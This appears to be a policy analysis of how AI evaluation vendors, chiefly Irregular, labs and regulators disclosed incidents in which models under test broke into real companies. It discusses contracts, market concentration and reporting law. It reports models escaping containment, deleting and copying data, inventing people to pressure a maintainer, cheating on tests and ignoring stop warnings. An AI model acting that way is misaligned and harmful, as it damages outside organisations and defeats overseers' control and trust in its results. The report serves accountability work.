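Epoch published an incident report that named the vendor, so Trajectory Labs couldn't keep the matter between itself and its client. Few victims are as well placed to do this as Epoch, which studies AI and has readers who care about failed evaluations. A small company whose website happens to share a name with a fictional one has neither advantage. The case shows that an affected third party can make a vendor's failure public, but other victims can't be relied on to do the same.

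### What the accounts can show about motive

Irregular's August post understated its failure. It gave no total, described a problem that affected several scenarios as if it came from one, and implied that every affected client had spoken. This doesn't prove that Irregular was protecting its sales. A company could write the same post because its lawyers were cautious, its clients had asked for discretion and its audit was disorganized.

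Irregular's post counts against the theory that vendors gain from drama. Irregular ended by saying that the incidents showed the need for rigorous testing, which it sells, but it also said that the target was easy to break into and that most frontier models could have done it. A company trying to frighten customers into buying would have exaggerated how hard the target was to break into and how few models could do it.

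AISI seems to have been more candid than Irregular, perhaps because it doesn't charge fees for testing. But its incident was also easier to disclose, because AISI had found no lasting harm, it had opened the internet connection on purpose, and two labs were involved rather than four. Anthropic published more than either of them, even though it is also a commercial company.

The sample is also far too small to show whether being a paid vendor affects candour. Even if it had no effect, Irregular, the only vendor among the six organisations in the table, would have a one in six chance of ranking as the least forthcoming. It isn't clear that Irregular does rank last, since Google said less and said it later.

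Comparing one organisation's disclosures with each other is more informative, as the researchers in Gujarat did with auditors who worked under two sets of rules. OpenAI described two incidents in one post and gave far more detail about the one on which AISI was publishing its own report. Anthropic described its models more harshly as METR prepared to examine them. Irregular acknowledged a fourth client only after the press had found it. Each of these has an innocent explanation, usually that the organisation knew more by then or had less to lose. Together they suggest that an organisation's candour depended more on whether somebody else was about to disclose the same facts than on who was paying it.

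## What contracts let a tester say

Irregular's contracts with the labs don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't check whether it was free to name a fourth client or publish a total. Contracts Finder (2024), the British government's procurement site, records that the science department awarded the company, then called Pattern Labs, £459,000 to design tests of dangerous AI abilities. The notice gives the price, dates and a description of the work, but no terms on confidentiality. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, one lab confirmed that it worked with outside testing organisations but preferred not to name them.

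### The terms OpenAI has published

In November 2025, OpenAI published a set of clauses from its agreements with testers. These clauses are the best guide to what a vendor may have signed. OpenAI calls them illustrative, so Irregular's terms may differ. But OpenAI lists Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 among the work it reviewed before publication, so Irregular has probably accepted similar terms.

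These clauses require the tester to keep confidential its own "work product", the output of any unreleased model, and whatever it learns about OpenAI's business and technology. The tester may use its work for research or teaching, but not commercially, and OpenAI must approve any publication in writing first.

If a model escaped its test environment, the transcript would be confidential because it is the output of an unreleased model. The network logs would probably count as work product, though the published clauses don't define that term. The vendor would have a stronger claim to speak freely about its own mistake of leaving a connection open, but it could hardly explain why the mistake mattered without describing what the model did with the connection.

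The right to publish research doesn't clearly cover a notice about an accident, and none of the published clauses expressly lets a tester warn an organisation harmed by the test. A vendor could send a brief warning that didn't mention the client, and a sensible lab would be unlikely to object to a more detailed one, but a cautious vendor would still ask first, which would delay the warning.

The clauses have some exceptions. A tester can repeat facts that became public through no fault of its own. It can also disclose what a law or court requires, if it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. In one agreement, information other than trade secrets stops being confidential after two years, so a vendor under those terms could discuss much of a January 2026 accident in early 2028.

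OpenAI's definition of a non-public model includes unreleased versions of a public one. Vendors often test early versions, so a transcript can stay confidential long after the finished model is released.

The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so a vendor under such a clause couldn't quote it to defend its silence. Irregular said it timed its August post out of respect for customers' processes, but it may have waited because a contract required it to or only as a courtesy.

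Irregular also wrote that most of its findings matched what its clients had already disclosed. A company allowed to repeat only public facts would write a similar post. But its mention of a second website was new, so Irregular either had some freedom to add facts or had a client's permission to add this one.

None of the published clauses sets a deadline for telling OpenAI about an accident. In August, OpenAI promised to establish "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes", which suggests the existing ones were vague. AISI published its report a day after telling OpenAI, so OpenAI can't have had long to review the text, whatever AISI's agreement provides.

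### Review before publication

METR has been unusually open about the limits on what it can publish. METR (2026) explained that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account of evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for secrets, and it says it didn't change any conclusion because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max described the same terms.

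OpenAI describes the review as a check of factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. Reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have gone through it. Checking accuracy is reasonable for a test score, but it would give OpenAI a lot of influence if the tester and OpenAI disagreed about who had caused an accident.

OpenAI has approved the publication of some unwelcome findings. METR reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR also admitted that its own test hadn't produced a robust measurement of the length of task the model could complete. Its estimate was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating. So a tester can disclose its own failure under OpenAI's terms, at least when no outsider has been harmed and the lab has little to lose.

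METR's Sato listed what METR had removed from its earlier report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato says the removals didn't affect the conclusions. But after an escaped test, the model's reasoning may be the best evidence of what went wrong, as it was with Opus 4.7.

Anthropic has tried an arrangement that makes such removals easier to judge. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it also commented publicly on what Anthropic had removed, finding the removals justified on balance and accurately marked. METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions of a later review of an Anthropic risk report, with an appendix on the differences. After an evaluator failure, someone other than the vendor and the lab would have to review the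 removals, because both could benefit from them.

METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, METR prepared a private report on each of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and a joint public report of more than 300 pages. The firm doesn't say in its announcement who decided what went into the public report.

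Labs have continued to press for control over what outside evaluators can publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control because findings could reveal trade secrets. Both companies had by then published accounts of their own models' break-ins, so they may object less to disclosure than to someone else deciding what to disclose.

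### The confidentiality clause in ISO/IEC 17025

Testing laboratories in other fields, such as drinking water or steel, follow an international standard called ISO/IEC 17025. Its confidentiality clause covers everything a laboratory obtains or creates during its work, according to *4.2 Confidentiality*, an unofficial summary. The laboratory must keep this information secret unless the law requires disclosure or the customer agrees to it, and must tell the customer in advance what it intends to publish. If the law requires it to release something, it must tell the customer what it released, unless the law prohibits telling them.

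The clause protects the customer. It covers what the laboratory creates as well as what it receives, so it would cover a vendor's own logs, including the record of the vendor's mistake. It also covers information about the customer that comes from other people, such as complainants. If a company found an intruder in its systems, traced it to an AI vendor and complained, the vendor could discuss the complaint with its customer, tell nobody else, and still comply.

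The exception for disclosure required by law helps outsiders only if some law requires a report. This is a bigger problem for AI evaluation vendors than for most laboratories, because an AI model being tested could break into an outsider's computer, while a steel sample could not.

### Several clients and one fault

Confidentiality is harder to manage when one fault affects several competing clients. Once Anthropic had told Irregular about the open connection, Irregular needed to warn the other labs that had used the same environment. But telling OpenAI what an Anthropic model had done would reveal something about a competitor's product. If the model was unreleased, it might also reveal that a launch was near. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar risk, that evaluators who work for several labs will unintentionally carry knowledge from one lab to another.

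A vendor can avoid most of this by reporting the fault without discussing the model. It can tell all its clients that its tests ran with an open connection and that they should check their transcripts. This reveals nothing about a rival. Irregular apparently went slightly further, telling OpenAI that other labs had related incidents. OpenAI's account of AISI's test was also discreet, referring to Anthropic only as "another lab".

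Secrecy within a vendor can also make a shared fault harder to notice. METR gives each unreleased model a codename and lets only the researchers evaluating a model see its output (METR, 2026). If two teams each saw one similar strange run, they might not find out about each other's. METR shares its tasks and infrastructure more widely among its staff, which should help them notice faults in the test environment, where Irregular's fault was. Irregular hasn't explained how it separates its clients' work.

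Telling the public is harder than warning clients because there are so few labs. If a vendor was known to serve six labs and said four were affected, a reader with no other information would put each lab's chance of being affected at two thirds. By 7 August, three labs had confirmed their cases, so admitting to a fourth would have sent reporters to the few that remained.

METR warns its staff that even confirming they don't have access to something reveals information by exclusion. A vendor that wants to protect its clients therefore has to refuse every time it is asked whether other clients were affected, even when none were. On this view, Irregular was right to refuse when Martin asked about other clients.

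But Irregular could have disclosed more and still protected Google. It could have published how many outside organisations its tests had reached, and roughly how long the connection had been open, without pointing to any particular lab.

Waiting for clients to speak first also lets the slowest one delay or block publication. If Irregular had waited for all four labs, it would have published at least five weeks later, and perhaps never. The summary of its post implied that it had waited for all of them, but a later passage referred to letting "some of the relevant parties" complete their disclosures. That phrase was accurate, and may be as close as Irregular felt it could come to admitting that one client hadn't spoken. Security researchers face a similar problem when a software maker is slow to fix a flaw, so many set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish anyway.

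### Fear of lawsuits and prosecution

A vendor may also keep quiet for legal reasons. Hacking laws mostly target people who knowingly enter a computer without permission. Irregular apparently didn't know its tests were reaching real companies, so prosecution over the accident seems unlikely. The risk would be much greater for a vendor that learned of a break-in and kept running the same test.

A civil claim is easier to imagine. A company that lost records could argue that the vendor and the lab were careless, and a public admission would support that argument. Negligence usually depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* argues that people are coming to see cyber incidents caused by AI agents as foreseeable risks. If so, each accident that becomes public makes it harder for vendors and labs to argue that they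 could not have foreseen the next one.

Some of Irregular's wording would suit a company worried about lawsuits. Writing that internet access was "unintentionally made available" helps rebut an accusation of deliberate hacking, although it also concedes a mistake. Its criticism of the affected website's security could also help shift some of the blame. Irregular's spokesperson told Martin that there were "no current open issues" but wouldn't clarify whether this meant faults in the test environment or undisclosed break-ins. That refusal is consistent with legal caution, but it would be equally useful to a company protecting its sales.

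Legal exposure is a weaker reason for withholding a total. The affected organisations have the clearest grounds to sue, and Irregular says it made sure they were notified. Once they know, hiding the total from others does little to prevent their claims, though it might reduce attention from regulators. Anthropic disclosed the harm its model had done despite similar exposure, but a start-up might not survive a lawsuit that Anthropic could easily afford.

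### Whether an exception would do harm

Labs have good reasons to insist on confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could work out details of a model's size and design even from ordinary test data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Hurel and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved researchers in 2023. The full model ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. If labs couldn't rely on testers to keep secrets, they would probably give them less access, and testers would find less. METR itself defends OpenAI's right to check reports for sensitive information.

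Charnock and colleagues also list reputational damage among the risks of wider access, because worrying model behaviour could become public. Embarrassment does hurt a lab, but it is a much weaker reason for secrecy than the risk of model theft, especially when an outsider has been harmed.

A contract could protect confidential information about the model and still include a narrow exception for evaluator failures. The tester would first have to fix the fault, warn those affected and give its clients a fixed notice period, say 30 days. It could then publish how many outside organisations its tests had reached, over roughly what period, and what it had done wrong, leaving out the clients' names, the models, the transcripts and the test results. With such a clause, Irregular could have published approximately how many organisations its tests had reached by the end of August, without naming Google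 or helping anyone copy a model.

The exception would still have drawbacks. A vendor with only one client would identify that client by disclosing anything. Blame can also be hard to divide, as it was between Irregular and Anthropic, and a vendor admitting its own part would be tempted to mention its client's. The client would reasonably want a chance to reply.

Labs might also avoid vendors that insisted on the exception. AISI's experience is mildly encouraging, because it published its failure within a week and was still testing OpenAI's models later in the year. But a lab may find it harder to refuse a government institute than to replace a start-up, so a vendor that was the only one asking for the exception would be taking a bigger risk than AISI did.

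Vendors might welcome the exception if their competitors had to accept it too. In a post, Irregular called for clearer ways for organisations to coordinate and share information when tests go wrong. If every lab used the same clause, a vendor could admit a failure without first persuading its slowest client, and a lab couldn't avoid the clause by choosing a more discreet vendor.

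## What the market shows about concentration and reputation

A lab can more easily replace a careless vendor, or find a more discreet one, when more vendors can do the work. Economists would normally measure this concentration by each vendor's share of labs' spending on outside tests, but neither labs nor vendors publish those figures. Some of the testers that each lab has used are publicly known.

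### How many labs share each tester

The table covers links to Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google that have become public through incident reports, a survey and statements by the testers or their lawyers.

| Tester | Main work for labs | Labs linked to it | Staff | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Cybersecurity | All four | About 50 | $80 million from investors |
| METR | Length of tasks a model can complete, reviews of risk reports | All four | 21 to 50 | Non-profit |
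| Apollo Research | Deception | Anthropic, OpenAI | 15 to 20 | Non-profit |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, among other risks | Anthropic, OpenAI | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million a year from the government |

All four labs have used the same commercial vendor for cybersecurity testing. All four have also worked with METR, so sharing a tester isn't limited to paid vendors. AISI is the only other cybersecurity tester in the table, and it is listed for only two of the labs.

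The true number of testers is probably higher. Checking all of the labs' system cards would probably add names, and at least one lab prefers not to name its testers. OpenAI calls Irregular "one of our external cybersecurity testing partners", which implies at least one more, although that could be AISI. The table also counts a tester that ran a few exercises the same as one that supplied most of a lab's evidence, and some of the relationships it lists may have ended.

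A bigger problem is that some of these links became public only because a test failed. Irregular's *Publications* page lists work on nine named models in 2025, four from Anthropic, five from OpenAI and none from Meta or Google. Someone who used that list to measure concentration at the end of 2025 would have counted two labs, but models from four labs later broke into real companies.

Google's link to Irregular was public by 11 August, when Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) described Google as a user of Irregular's tests. Admitting to a fourth affected client would therefore have identified Google as the likely client, which strengthens Irregular's case for refusing to say whether there was one.

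### Whether more vendors would be safer

The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) argues that the concentration of testing in one small start-up was a greater danger than the fault itself. The article weakens its case by counting OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in among Irregular's failures, when OpenAI says the two were separate. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* points out that Irregular also had no part in an incident involving Kimi, a Chinese model that Frontier Security was testing. Irregular had no part in AISI's incident either, and more competition for Irregular wouldn't have prevented any of these incidents.

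Still, one vendor's open connection affected four labs. Suppose each vendor has a 10% chance of making such a mistake in a given year. If four labs share one vendor, there is a 10% chance that all four are affected. If each lab has its own vendor, and the vendors' mistakes are independent, there is a 34% chance that at least one lab is affected but only a 1 in 10,000 chance that all four are. In both cases, an average of 0.4 labs are affected per year.

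With separate vendors, failures would therefore be smaller but more frequent, and the public might hear about fewer of them, because in the earlier worked example a vendor with one affected client kept quiet while a vendor with four disclosed. Sharing a vendor also helped the labs in July, because Irregular could warn the others once Anthropic found the fault. If each lab had hired a different firm, the other labs would have learned nothing about their own tests from Anthropic's discovery.

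### Irregular's money and its investors

Dan Lahav, who had worked on AI research at IBM, and Omer Nevo, who had worked in Google's research department, founded Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, in 2023. In September 2025 the company announced it had raised $80 million. Wilson Sonsini (2025), its law firm, described this as seed and Series A funding, the first two stages of investment in a start-up. Globes cites a CNBC report that put the company's value at $450 million at the time.

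Irregular (2025) said only that its annual revenue had reached "millions". If that means less than $10 million, investors valued the company at more than 45 times its yearly revenue. They were paying for expected growth. Losing a contract would hurt a company valued this way mainly if it changed investors' view of how much testing AI labs would buy, or of whether Irregular would win the work.

Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures led the 2025 investment in Irregular. Sequoia has also invested in OpenAI. Thrive Capital, one of two firms reported to be leading Irregular's next round, led OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in 2024. Irregular therefore shares at least one investor with OpenAI, a lab it tests, and may soon share two.

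Shared investors could affect disclosure in either direction. An investor with a large stake in OpenAI and a small one in Irregular might want Irregular to keep quiet about an embarrassing OpenAI model, or to test that model harshly because a dangerous release would damage the larger investment. There is no evidence that any investor influenced what Irregular published, and Thrive's investment was still under negotiation more than a month after Irregular's August post.

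### What the failure cost

Irregular's business suffered some immediate setbacks. The company paused the affected evaluations, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Irregular had cut off internet access for every model it tested. According to Semafor's unnamed source, Irregular didn't plan to restore access until it had a new containment process. If realistic tests sometimes need the internet, as Irregular argues, the company was temporarily selling a less realistic product.

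Irregular's reputation among security specialists suffered too. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that an outside reader couldn't test anything in the company's August post. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec thought Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before selling tests. But neither critic is known to buy tests of frontier models, so their criticism may not have reduced Irregular's sales.

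The labs that buy these evaluations were much less critical. When OpenAI disclosed its incident on 4 August, it said it would continue its partnership with Irregular and contribute to the company's white paper. A week later, Globes reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were still working with Irregular. No lab has publicly said that it stopped.

Nevo went further in September, telling Globes that Irregular had lost no clients, that its relationships with them had grown stronger and that more people were applying for jobs. This is the company's own account, and Nevo gave the interview before Google's case became public. Nevo also said that Google and OpenAI had "become our clients", but Irregular did not win either of them after the failures. Its publications show work on OpenAI's models from April 2025, and the tests in which Google's models broke out took place in May 2026.

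Irregular has since published new research. Markovic (2026) reported on 30 November, in *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data*, that the company had tested OpenAI and Anthropic models under expanded cyber access programmes. So neither lab had cut it off completely, though such access is different from a contract to test an unreleased model.

On 23 September, five days after Google confirmed its break-ins, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported that Thrive and Greenoaks Capital were leading a new round that would more than triple Irregular's 2025 valuation, to $1.5 billion. The round wasn't final, and Irregular didn't respond to the newspaper's questions about it. No report that the round had closed seems to have appeared by early December, so the $1.5 billion is best treated as a price under discussion.

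### Why the labs may have stayed

DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks of its breach becoming public, while Irregular seems to have kept all four labs. The labs may have stayed because they thought its failure wasn't very serious, or was partly their own, as Anthropic implied with the word "misunderstanding". According to Globes, Irregular blamed both its own network configuration and a setup in its customers' software. Google also treated the break-ins as minor. According to a news report that Willison quotes, it told reporters that its model had ended each intrusion once it determined that the systems belonged to a real company.

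If the labs' assessment was right, reputation could still be disciplining vendors even though the labs stayed with Irregular. They have transcripts the public hasn't seen, and they knew Irregular had warned them promptly, so a vendor that looks evasive to a journalist can still look reliable to its clients. But the labs aren't neutral judges, because treating the fault as minor also makes their own models' behaviour look less serious.

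The labs may also have had no better option. AISI and OpenAI had both just had their own containment failures, so a lab wanting a visibly safer tester in August would have struggled to find one. A new vendor would have needed time to build private challenges, and its results would have been hard to compare with those for older models.

One of the other firms, Gray Swan in Pittsburgh, attacks leading models before release to find their weaknesses. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Semafor that a tester could follow every best practice and still need new ones, though he could have used Irregular's troubles to win business. Perhaps he believed it, or perhaps a rival that runs similar risks doesn't want clients to become less forgiving.

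The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reports a similar view from Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI's hacking abilities. He thought the world needed companies like Irregular, but with better safeguards. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* calls the company "an indispensable partner", but Sequoia is promoting its own investment. None of this shows that a lab tried to replace Irregular and failed.

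Labs can also punish a vendor without leaving. A lab could pay less, inspect the vendor's work more or send its next model elsewhere, and outsiders might not notice for months.

### What $1.5 billion can't settle

Investors were paying high prices for security companies in general. *Method Security raises $140M at a $1.4B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a firm whose AI tools test defences as an attacker would. Thrive was again among the lead investors. The Jerusalem Post's *Phenomenal leap* reports a $1 billion valuation for Corma, an Israeli company founded the year before. Globes' *Ribon given $1.5b valuation in unique investment structure* (2026) reports that another Israeli company was valued at $1.5 billion before it existed.

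These companies don't do the same work as Irregular, and companies that fail to raise money rarely announce it, so this sample may overstate what investors were willing to pay. But it shows why a higher valuation can hide a penalty. If the value of comparable companies had quadrupled since September 2025, Irregular would have been worth $1.8 billion without the incidents, and a price of $1.5 billion would mean that the incidents had reduced its value by about 17%. If comparable companies had only doubled in value, Irregular would have been worth $900 million without the incidents, and at $1.5 billion it would seem to have gained from the publicity.

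Irregular may have gained from the incidents, even though its own post played down what the models had done. Globes wrote that the reports had "generated a buzz around the business", and people who had never heard of Irregular now knew that leading labs relied on it. The incidents may also have persuaded investors that labs would need more testing.

The valuation also reflects investors' judgement, which may differ from the labs'. Investors may expect Irregular to earn most of its future income from governments or from work on defences, both of which Nevo mentioned to Globes. They might also have thought the failure was serious but invested because they expected the market to grow fast. The claim that reputation failed still lacks evidence of a lab that considered the failure serious, had a good alternative and stayed with Irregular anyway. Such a lab's spending with Irregular before and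 after July would be more informative than Irregular's valuation.

### What another vendor might conclude

Irregular publicly admitted a basic mistake, and its clients apparently stayed. Another vendor that discovers a breach could conclude that disclosure is fairly safe. But Irregular had told its clients quickly, so its experience doesn't show how labs would treat a vendor that hid a breach from them. They would probably be much harsher.

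It is even weaker evidence about whether a vendor benefits from telling the public. In the earlier example, the vendor lost 10 if it disclosed and 30 if it stayed silent and was exposed, so disclosing was worthwhile if the chance of exposure was above one third. Suppose the labs are forgiving and both losses fall to a fifth, 2 and 6. The threshold is still one third, so the vendor makes the same choice.

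A contract penalty changes this. If disclosing a failure without permission costs the vendor another 10, disclosure costs 12 in total. Silence costs at most 6, even if exposure is certain, so a vendor that cares only about money will never disclose without its client's consent. Under the original, harsher losses, it would still disclose despite the penalty if the chance of exposure were above two thirds. More forgiving clients can therefore make a vendor less likely to disclose its failures, unless their contracts also permit disclosure.

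## Whether mandatory reporting would reach the tester

A vendor with a legal duty to report a failure wouldn't need its client's permission. The clauses OpenAI has published let a tester disclose whatever the law requires, and ISO/IEC 17025 makes the same exception. California, New York and the EU have all adopted incident-reporting rules for advanced AI. But each puts the duty to report on the AI lab, and none clearly covers the break-ins in Irregular's tests.

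### The rules so far

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

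The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act requires labs to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which labs can sign as one way of complying, though Meta declined to sign in 2025.

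| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models |
| What counts | Deaths or injuries, catastrophic harm, some deception of the developer | Same as California | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches |
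| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Whether the public sees the report | No, only anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | No, only anonymised yearly totals from 2028 | No, reports are confidential |
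| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of yearly sales |

### Why the American laws would have missed the break-ins

Both American laws cover unreleased models, because they define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. Their definition of deployment excludes giving a model to an evaluator, so a lab doesn't have to publish a transparency report before the test. But the duty to report incidents doesn't depend on deployment.

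The break-ins do not qualify because they did too little harm. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law's text, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, one from a loss of control of the model and the other from someone stealing or tampering with it. Another is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. A cyberattack that a model carries out by itself is one of the listed causes, but it counts only at that scale. Anthropic's model deleted a company's records, which presumably caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

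The remaining kind of incident, which requires no casualties, is one where a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. Even AISI's incident, in which Mythos 5 invented people to pressure a software maintainer, doesn't fit this definition well, because the model deceived the maintainer, not Anthropic.

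Even a far worse accident wouldn't have required Irregular to report it, because Irregular doesn't train frontier models. The same is true of AISI. Both states let members of the public report incidents, so a vendor or a hacked company could do so. But officials don't have to review those reports, and a vendor that reported voluntarily couldn't rely on the contractual exception for disclosures the law requires. SB 53 also bars developers from silencing employees who assess these risks, but this probably doesn't protect a vendor's staff.

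New York's law (State Senate *S. 8828*) could even make a vendor's position worse. It preserves a large developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for an incident, so a lab could blame its vendor in a confidential report that the vendor never sees.

### Whether the EU's rules cover a model under test

A break-in fits the EU's idea of a serious incident much better, because the Code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. But the Act may not cover the model. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reprinted in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) argues that this leaves a structural gap, because the duties to test a model, secure it and report serious incidents apply only if the model is on the market.

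Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes the same view. He told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

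The Commission's reading has some support. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that a related exemption, for AI systems under development, doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A lab could answer that its test was supposed to be a simulation. The Code also commits its signatories to managing risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act to models that the Act excludes.

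Scannell's reading would exclude the prerelease version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's internal research model. It would be harder to apply to a model already on sale, because the Code treats a version with its safeguards off as the same model. Irregular normally runs at least one older model for comparison, so one batch of tests could include both a model the Act covers and one it doesn't. An incident caused by the same open connection could then be reportable or not, depending on which model found the connection.

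If the official's position prevails, the location of the affected organisations also matters. The labs and Irregular have mostly not named them, so outsiders can't tell whether any were in the EU.

How serious an incident must be to require a report is also unclear. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it. Yet *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that OpenAI has also filed a report that the Act may not have required. Labs seem to be deciding for themselves what to report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

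### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission may soon have to defend its reading. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said on 14 October that the AI Office had asked companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic as two of the companies asked, and said the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Huxiu reports that the first requests went to more than 30 companies in August, so there may have been more than one round.

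On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both labs. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg said these could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The planned investigations concern the Hugging Face break-in, in which Irregular had no part, and attacks by Anthropic's models on three organisations, which happened in Irregular's environments. Bloomberg's report doesn't mention investigations of Meta or Google, whose models also broke out of Irregular's tests. There is no sign that the Commission has questioned Irregular, but it could learn a lot about the company from the labs' answers on external evaluation.

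People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission took that view of Anthropic's case, a lab might have to answer for a vendor's poor containment. The lab would then have good reason to inspect the vendor's network before a test, but also more to lose if an accident there became public.

### When the clock would have started

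If the break-ins had counted as incidents everywhere and testers had shared the labs' duties, the deadlines would have been roughly as follows.

| | Knew of its own case | New York, 72 hours | EU Code, 5 days | California, 15 days | First public statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July | 29 July | 8 August | 30 July |
| Irregular | 27 July | 30 July | 1 August | 11 August | 14 August |
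| OpenAI | 29 July | 1 August | 3 August | 13 August | 4 August |
| Google | About 31 July | 3 August | 5 August | 15 August | 18 September |

Anthropic and OpenAI each made their disclosures public a day after the EU deadline, so the rules would barely have sped them up. Google would have had to tell a regulator about six weeks before it told the public. However, these reports are all confidential, so the public might still not have learned about the fourth lab until September.

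When the 72 hours would start is open to argument. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts them when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Anthropic found signs of internet access on 23 July, a day before it had identified the three incidents. The gap was much longer at OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. It disclosed the break-in two months later.

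The longest delay was the period of about six months when Irregular's connection was open before anyone noticed. None of these deadlines would have shortened it, because they all start only once someone notices the problem.

Confidential reports would also do little to change a vendor's decision about telling the public. In the earlier worked example, a vendor with one affected client preferred to disclose if the law made just over one in six failures public. Under these laws, only anonymised totals become public, though officials may share a report with other agencies and its contents could become public that way.

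### What data-breach law adds

Laws on personal data apply regardless of who trained a model. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation responsible for personal data must normally report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, the organisation must also tell those people.

When Opus 4.7 copied a company's user data in bulk, any duty to report the breach would have fallen first on that company. But the company couldn't report a breach it didn't know about. A vendor or lab that keeps quiet can therefore delay a report that the law requires its victim to make.

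The vendor's own duties are less certain. If the copied data reached Irregular's machines, Irregular may have become responsible for securing and deleting it, and might have had to report a second breach if the data then leaked. A contractor that handles personal data for a lab must tell the lab promptly about any breach of that data. American state laws vary, but they generally require the owner of the data to notify the people affected, and anyone storing the data for the owner to notify the owner. A vendor whose test accidentally copied a stranger's database doesn't fit either description well. The GDPR might not apply to a vendor based in Israel and the United States if the company it harmed was outside the EU.

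No law clearly required Irregular to tell the affected organisations what its tests had done, though data law or ordinary negligence law could sometimes require a warning. The Next Web's statement that Irregular had no disclosure obligations to anyone it damaged may therefore be slightly too strong.

### A duty on the tester itself

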